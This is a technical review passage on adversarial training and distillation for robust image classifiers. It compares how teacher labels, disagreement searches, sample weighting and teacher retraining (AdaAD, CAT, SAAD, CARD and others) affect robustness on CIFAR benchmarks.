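The target in the first term comes from the image that favours the teacher, and the target in the second comes from the student's own image. Li and colleagues tested each term alone without changing the search, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack with the first target, 51.83% with the second, and 52.46% with both. The choice between the targets made almost no difference, though combining them may help a little.

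The second term alone is almost the AdaAD loss, applied to images from a different search. AdaAD reached 52.02% in the same tests, so images from the joint search were no better than AdaAD's for a student trained on the same kind of label. CGARD beats AdaAD by 0.44 points, but only when the extra label is added.

The comparison of search methods is evidence for the perturbation instead, since the joint search gave a student 1.45 points more robust than the sequential search did. However, the two versions differ in more than the order of the search. The sequential version uses a one-way KL divergence and chooses the teacher's image by an older procedure, while the joint version averages the KL divergence in both directions and applies the limit on cross-entropy. Choosing a different x_T also changes the label the student learns from. The 1.45-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect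 of changes to the perturbation and the label.

### Robust partners that disagree

In CAT, Liu, Kuang and colleagues train two robust networks together using different methods, such as TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises differences between a network's clean and perturbed logits. Each network generates perturbed images by attacking only itself, using its own method's attack. It then learns mostly from its partner's output on those images, with a weight of 95%, and a little from its own method's loss.

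The partner network supplies labels but is not used to search for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained alone had 49.21% accuracy under AutoAttack with TRADES and 48.48% with ALP. When the two networks were trained together, they reached 51.02% and 50.85%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 24.23% and 23.51% when the networks were trained alone to 27.17% and 26.90% when they were trained together. A second network's labels can therefore add about two to three points without any search for disagreement, even when that network is no larger or more robust than the first.

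Liu, Kuang and colleagues also claim that pairs gain more when their methods disagree more. They measured disagreement as the share of images that separately trained networks assign to different classes, and compared three pairs. In the table, AT is ordinary adversarial training, and the AutoAttack column gives a value for each network in the pair.

| Pair | Disagreement | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
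|---|---|---|---|
| AT and ALP | 18.98% | 53.11% | 49.74%, 49.96% |
| TRADES and ALP | 21.05% | 54.44% | 51.02%, 50.85% |
| AT and TRADES | 22.54% | 54.52% | 50.52%, 50.86% |

Three pairs are too few to establish a correlation between disagreement and robustness, and the two pairs with the highest disagreement differ by less than 0.1 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the pair with the most disagreement is not the most robust. TRADES explains the figures just as well, since it is the strongest of the three methods when used alone and is missing only from the weakest pair. Pairs of networks trained with the same method also improved, though less than mixed pairs, so a partner network's labels help even without a deliberate difference in training.

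Disagreement can affect training in one further way, by deciding which images count most. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, trained three small networks whose averaged output gives the final prediction. The perturbed images come from an ordinary attack on this ensemble. When network a trains, the loss includes a penalty on the difference between its clean and perturbed outputs. The weight of the penalty depends on how far the other two networks, b and c, disagree about the correct class:

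weight = exp(μ · |p_b − p_c|)

Here p_b and p_c are the probabilities that b and c assign to the correct class on the perturbed image. With μ = 5, the weight is 1 if the two probabilities are equal, and 7.4 if one is 80% and the other is 40%.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty without this weighting raised the ensemble's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.36% to 59.74%, and adding the weighting raised it to 60.48%. Disagreement could explain only the extra 0.74 points. A stronger penalty could also explain them, because the weight is never below 1 and so increases the penalty on average. A fair control would apply the same average weight to every image.

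The paper did not test the weighting alone under AutoAttack. It reports that raising μ improved robustness to PGD but slightly reduced robustness to AutoAttack, so the gain may not hold under a stronger attack. An earlier version of the method applied the penalty only where b and c were both right or both wrong, nearly the opposite of the final rule, and it also improved robustness. This makes it doubtful that disputed images most need the extra penalty.

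### A standard network that supplies only labels

The experiments so far in this section all pair robust networks. For a standard partner, the most informative case is Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training, in which Cui and colleagues use the standard network's output as a label but leave it out of the search. The method makes an ordinary PGD attack on the robust network G, then trains both networks on

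‖G(x+δ) − F(x)‖² + CE(F(x), y)

The first term is the squared distance between the logits, and the second keeps the standard network F accurate. G never trains directly on the correct labels. A simpler version uses a fixed, pretrained standard network. The table compares both versions with ordinary adversarial training, for a WideResNet-34-10 attacked with 20-step PGD.

| Target for the robust network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
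|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| Logits of a fixed standard network | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| Logits of a standard network trained alongside | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

Robust accuracy rose by 2.5 to 6.8 points and clean accuracy by up to 6.8 points. The standard network cannot have contributed through the perturbation, so these gains must come from its labels. Comparing the lower two rows does not isolate the effect of training the networks together, because the fixed network was an ensemble of two large networks and the jointly trained one was a ResNet-18.

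Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit to how a standard network relates the classes. In their account, a standard network may confuse a dog with a cat, whereas an attack can make a robust network confuse a dog with a truck, and the standard network's logits discourage the less reasonable mistake. They did not test this explanation, for example by scrambling the logits of the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, they tested the form of the target in a version of the method combined with TRADES. Adding the correct label to G's loss reduced accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 55.50%, and replacing the squared distance with a KL divergence reduced it to 56.10%. Changing the training loss alone, with no disagreement search, changed accuracy by about as much as the whole lead of concurrent training over TRADES on ResNet-18.

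AutoAttack gives a more modest picture. Cui and colleagues tested the combination with TRADES at two weights of the TRADES penalty:

| Training of WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| With the standard network, penalty weight 0 | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
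| With the standard network, penalty weight 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

With the penalty weight at 0, robustness is almost the same as with TRADES, and clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. With the weight at 6, robustness improves by half a point on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy falls. On CIFAR-100, robustness improves by 2.5 points and clean accuracy also rises. The standard network's labels thus mostly raise clean accuracy at a given level of robustness, as Liu, Lau and colleagues found when they compared standard and robust partners.

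Concurrent training takes its labels from the same source and also searches by attacking only the robust network. Its gains over ordinary adversarial training are similar in kind and often smaller. The labels are therefore enough to explain these gains, and no published experiment with a standard partner network shows an additional gain from searching for disagreement.

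## Which network is right when they disagree?

When two networks assign different classes to an image, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. DeepXplore settled such cases by majority vote, which requires at least three networks. With only two, the training target has to come from another source. A target also has to be chosen when both networks predict the right class with different confidence, since a search for the greatest KL divergence can end at such an image too.

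Training images have labels, so it is easy to check which network is right about the class. But if a network learns only from those labels, the method is ordinary adversarial training, and the second network does not affect the target.

### Possible targets

For a perturbed version x′ of a clean image x, the trained network can learn to match:

- the correct label of x, as in ordinary adversarial training
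- the reference network's output on x, as in concurrent training and RSLAD
- the reference network's output on x′, as in AdaAD

The clean image's correct label is the safest of these, but a large enough perturbation changes what the image shows, so the label may no longer apply. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) studies perturbations that make people see a different class. It reports that someone must explicitly set the labels of such images before training on them, and that there is a trade-off between robustness to these images and robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

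*PUMA* (2024) weakens the attack on images near a class boundary, so that it does not push them into another class while training keeps their old label. Nobody can compute an image's distance to the true boundary, so the method uses the distance to a pretrained robust network's boundary. The correction therefore depends on a network that can be wrong. At 8/255, attacks should rarely cross the true boundary on CIFAR-10, where images of different classes lie far apart. Crossing is a more serious worry at 32/255, the largest budget in the AdaAD experiments.

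The reference network's output on the clean image also becomes outdated if the perturbation changes what the image shows. It can be wrong from the start too, though a standard network makes few mistakes on clean images. The network's output on the perturbed image can reflect a real change in the image, but the perturbation can also make that output wrong.

Some methods train the student on a mix of the teacher's output and the correct label. AKD, as Huang and colleagues describe it, uses an ordinary attack and the target β·T(x′) + (1−β)·y, where y is the correct label. ARD uses the same attack with T(x) as the target. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AKD was 1.2 points more robust than ARD with one teacher and 0.3 points less robust with another. So with a robust teacher, the choice of target makes little difference when the attack doesn't use the teacher.

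### If the reference is a standard network

Suppose G assigns a perturbed cat image a 70% probability of "cat" and a 30% probability of "dog". The standard network F assigns "cat" a probability of 99% on the clean image but only 2% on the perturbed one. A robust teacher assigns "cat" 60% on the perturbed image. If the loss is the KL divergence from the target to G's output, a training step changes G's "cat" logit in proportion to the target's probability for "cat" minus G's.

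| Target for G | Cat in the target | Loss | Push on G's "cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 100% | 0.357 | +0.30 |
| F on the clean image | 99% | 0.309 | +0.29 |
| Robust teacher on the perturbed image | 60% | 0.023 | −0.10 |
| F on the perturbed image | 2% | 1.089 | −0.68 |

Before the update, G classifies the image correctly. Training on F's output for the perturbed image pushes G towards "dog" more than twice as hard as training on the correct label pushes it towards "cat". Training on the robust teacher's output also lowers G's confidence, but G would still predict "cat" if it matched the teacher exactly. Mixing the correct label into F's wrong output keeps "cat" ahead only if the label gets at least about half the weight.

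The search makes this worse because it looks for the largest divergence, and so favours images where F is confidently wrong and G is right over images where the two differ mildly.

F's errors would also change which features G uses. In the linear example, F relies on the weak feature x₂, which G ignores. At (0.25, −0.15), F is wrong and G is right, giving the correct class a probability of 56%. Training G there on the correct label (100%) or F's output on the clean image (69%) would lower its weight on x₂, while training it on F's output on the perturbed image (45%) would raise the weight. At the search's other peak, (0.25, 0.35), all three targets would raise the weight, so using F's output on the perturbed image does no special harm.

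AdaAD trains a student to match its reference everywhere within the perturbation budget. If the reference is a standard ResNet-18, a student that fully matched it would also have its robust accuracy, which is 0.00% under AutoAttack. The same-input recipe therefore needs a reference that is reliable on perturbed images. Using F's output on the clean image as the target avoids this problem, because a network that matched that output throughout the budget would keep an answer that is usually correct.

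Methods that include a standard network tend to avoid this risk. Concurrent training and Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training both use its output on the clean image. The information bottleneck method from 2026 uses its robust teacher for perturbed images. CIARD also has a robust teacher, which Li and colleagues note is updated while the student trains. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) use an auxiliary standard network for a different purpose, which Lee and Chung describe as counteracting excessive margins. None of these results measures what happens when a robust network learns a standard network's predictions where the two disagree most, so the case against doing so depends on the argument above.

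### Trusting a robust teacher in part

Robust teachers make mistakes too. AutoAttack fools the WideResNet-34-20 teacher from the AdaAD experiments on 42% of test images. Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) therefore relies less on the teacher where it seems unreliable. Huang and colleagues combined this rule with AdaAD's search to make AdaIAD. The first figure in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack.

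| Student and dataset | Teacher under AutoAttack | AdaAD | AdaIAD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 85.58 / 51.37% | 85.04 / 52.96% | +1.59 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 86.75 / 50.06% | 87.08 / 50.74% | +0.68 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 83.79 / 47.66% | 84.63 / 49.29% | +1.63 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 86.80 / 47.97% | 85.69 / 46.03% | −1.94 |
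| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 62.19 / 26.74% | 62.49 / 27.98% | +1.24 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 61.44 / 25.91% | 61.24 / 26.43% | +0.52 |

When the teacher was another ResNet-18, the rule raised robust accuracy from 49.61% to 50.19%, so partial trust usually helps a little. But on CIFAR-10 it helped both students less with the weaker teacher, when it should have helped more if it worked by filtering out the teacher's mistakes. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so chance could explain some of these differences.

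### Weighting images by transfer

Later evidence suggests that a robust teacher's mistakes are a minor problem. In 2025, Lee and Chung took two very robust teachers that had produced weak ResNet-18 students, attacked the students on their training images, and found that the teachers classified 98.7% and 99.4% of the perturbed images correctly. Even where the teachers were least certain, they were right more than 94% of the time. When the remaining errors were corrected by swapping the teacher's highest probability with that of the correct class, a student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.35% to 50.07%.

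What set these teachers apart was how little the attacks on the student affected them. Let δ_S be the perturbation that attacks the student and δ_T the one that attacks the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

KL(T(x+δ_S) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x+δ_S) ‖ T(x+δ_T))

In words, the teacher's output under the student's perturbation is at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its clean output. This condition is weaker than transfer in the usual sense, because the teacher can still give the right answer.

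The share of transferable training images was 98% for the teacher with the best student, and 15% and 20% for the two teachers above. A correlation across teachers does not show that transfer is the cause, so they also split the images for one student. After 90 passes through all 50,000 images, they continued training on only part of the set:

| Images used after pass 90 | Number | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
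|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |

Training on only the transferable images, fewer than a tenth of the total, gave more robustness than training on the rest and almost as much as training on the full set. Clean accuracy was lower than with the full set.

Their method, SAAD, therefore keeps every image but weights it. Computing δ_T would require an attack on a large teacher, so SAAD uses the entropy of T(x+δ_S) as the weight. An image on which the teacher stays certain counts for almost nothing. Lee and Chung support this with a lower bound on the left side of the condition minus the right side:

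difference ≥ H(T(x+δ_S)) + log m

Here m is the smallest class probability in T(x+δ_T). They warn that the bound is not very informative when the teacher is overconfident. In fact, it can prove transfer only in a degenerate case, because with C classes the entropy H is at most log C and m is at most 1/C, so the right side is never above zero. The experiments give better support. Entropy ranks a random transferable image above a random non-transferable one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the weights came from the teacher's entropy on clean images instead, robust accuracy fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

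SAAD adds IGDM's gradient matching to AdaAD and speeds up the search with the linear estimate described earlier. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. TRADES, which has no teacher, reached 46.46%.

| Teacher under AutoAttack | AdaAD | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.55% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| 63.38% | 43.27% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| 57.71% | 52.43% | 52.55% | 52.69% |

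SAAD helps students of unsuitable teachers but barely improves those of a suitable one. Its students of the two stronger teachers are still less robust than the student plain AdaAD trains with the weakest teacher. Part of SAAD's gain comes from averaging the student's weights over roughly the second half of training. With the 63.38% teacher, adding the same averaging to AdaAD with IGDM raised the student's robust accuracy from 44.76% to 48.18%. That is 3.4 points of SAAD's 5.6-point gain, so the weighting and the faster search together account for the other 2.2.

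### Why a confident, correct teacher can do harm

In May 2026, Lee and Chung proposed a theory of these failures. It concerns the "unlearnable" training images, which all 60 of their ResNet-18 networks got wrong.

The theory uses an artificial two-class dataset. Each input has several patches, one of which carries a signal while the rest contain random noise. In most inputs, the signal is a feature u with a plus or minus sign that gives the class. In a few, it is a different feature, v. The student is a two-layer network whose weights stay orthogonal to v throughout training, so it cannot respond to v. The feature v stands for a robust pattern that a small network cannot represent.

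Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are confident when the signal is u. Only the "bad" teacher also recognises v. When the signal is v, it is confident, while the "good" teacher gives each class 50%.

The loss for one input has a simple gradient. Each training step pushes the student's output towards the correct class in proportion to

(teacher's probability for the correct class) − (student's probability for it)

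On an input with v, the student starts near 50%. The good teacher's target is also 50%, so the push is about zero. The bad teacher's target is almost 100%, so the push is about 0.5 and continues until the student becomes confident. The student cannot use v, so it memorises the input's noise, which is the only other thing that distinguishes it.

The main theorem states what follows, with high probability, if training lasts long enough:

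- With either teacher, the student learns u.
- With the good teacher, its error under attack on new inputs containing u tends to zero.
- With the bad teacher, that error is at least about one half, no better than guessing. An attacker can use the memorised noise to overpower u.

A companion theorem shows the same split for ordinary adversarial training, which succeeds when there are no v inputs and fails when there are a few. On v inputs, the difference between the gradient from the bad teacher and the gradient from the correct label shrinks exponentially with the dimension of the data. Distilling from such a teacher therefore amounts to adversarial training on labels that the student can fit only by memorising.

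The model assumes that the student does not respond to v, and this assumption most needs evidence from real networks. The model also uses the teacher's output on the clean input as the target and searches with an ordinary attack on the student, so it is closer to ARD than to AdaAD. In the experiments, however, students trained with AdaAD depended on the teacher's confidence in the same way.

Lee and Chung first simulated the model with 200 inputs and patches of dimension 100. As the share of v inputs grew, robust accuracy on the training data reached 100% with the bad teacher. Robust accuracy on new data fell sharply with the bad teacher but stayed high with the good one. The proof requires the dimension to be at least roughly the square of the number of inputs, so the simulation suggests that the effect also occurs outside the theorem's conditions.

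They then built CIFAR-10 training sets by replacing up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, and the results followed the same pattern. They also shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. The network fitted the meaningless labels almost perfectly, and its robust accuracy on test images followed the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did severe damage.

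The size of the unlearnable set depends on the budget, which gives another check. The two right-hand columns show the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students, with the teachers' entropy on unlearnable images in brackets.

| Budget | Images that all 60 networks got wrong | Uncertain teacher (1.906) | Confident teacher (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
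| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost no images are unlearnable, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 it makes a difference of 13.6 points. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but the theory predicts this pattern.

The theory also gives a practical rule for choosing a teacher. The rule is to train one network with ordinary adversarial training, collect the training images it gets wrong under attack, and measure each candidate teacher's entropy on them. Lee and Chung applied the rule to 19 public robust networks. The student's robustness had a correlation above 0.9 with the teacher's entropy, but the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict it.

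A standard network is usually confident on its training images, so by this account its clean output should be a poor target for a small robust network. Concurrent training may partly avoid this problem, because when α is 0.9, F's own targets are soft on the images that G cannot defend. That could be one reason G is most robust at that setting, but this is conjecture.

### Letting the student guide the teacher

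CARD, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, treats the student as the reference and retrains the teacher. Its search is a fixed-target attack on the teacher, so CARD never runs the student on the resulting image.

When given the perturbed image, the teacher then learns to match the student's output on the clean image. When given the clean image, it learns to match the student's output on an "inverse" adversarial example, a version perturbed to lower the student's loss on the correct label. The correct label therefore still influences the teacher, through the choice of perturbation. Student and teacher both classify over 96% of inverse examples correctly, compared with about 84% of clean images.

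A weaker network can mislead a stronger one, so Li and colleagues derived a condition under which its guidance is safe. Let q be the student's output, p the teacher's output after training, and m the student's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other. If m is positive and

KL(q ‖ p) < m²/2

then the teacher's answer is correct. The proof applies to any two distributions. In the earlier example, F's clean output of 99% cat has a margin of 0.98, so any divergence below 0.48 guarantees that G answers "cat" on the perturbed image, and the actual divergence was 0.309. F's output on the perturbed image has a negative margin and guarantees nothing. The condition therefore formalises the need for a trustworthy reference, but it cannot identify one without the label.

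CARD's gains are small but consistent. Li and colleagues added one cycle of it to AdaAD, with and without IGDM, for two students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.85 points (0.4 on average). A second cycle added almost nothing. On a ten-class subset of Tiny ImageNet with only 500 test images, the change ranged from −1 to +1 point, or five images either way, depending on the base method.

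The student also trains for longer with CARD, and an ablation on CIFAR-100 separates the effect of the longer training from that of the retrained teacher. The first figure is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 57.95 / 25.55% | 58.91 / 27.80% |
| AdaAD with extra training, same teacher | 57.09 / 26.15% | 58.48 / 27.92% |
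| CARD | 58.24 / 26.40% | 59.66 / 28.19% |

Retraining the teacher adds about 0.25 points of robustness for each student, though most of MobileNetV2's gain comes from the extra training. The benefit is clearer in clean accuracy, which is about 1.2 points higher than with extra training alone.

Another ablation changed what the teacher learned from before it resumed teaching a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

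| Target for the teacher | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 61.85% | 23.64% |
| Its own clean output and correct labels | 61.75% | 26.49% |
| Its own output on inverse examples | 61.49% | 26.74% |
| Student's output on inverse examples | 60.98% | 27.73% |
| Student's output on clean images | 58.76% | 27.96% |
| Both student signals (CARD) | 59.66% | 28.19% |

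The correct labels produced the least robust student, 4.2 points below plain AdaAD. Lee and Chung's theory would predict this if the labels made the teacher more confident on images that the student cannot learn. The teacher may also have overfitted during the extra adversarial training. Measuring the teacher's entropy on those images before and after retraining would help separate the two explanations.
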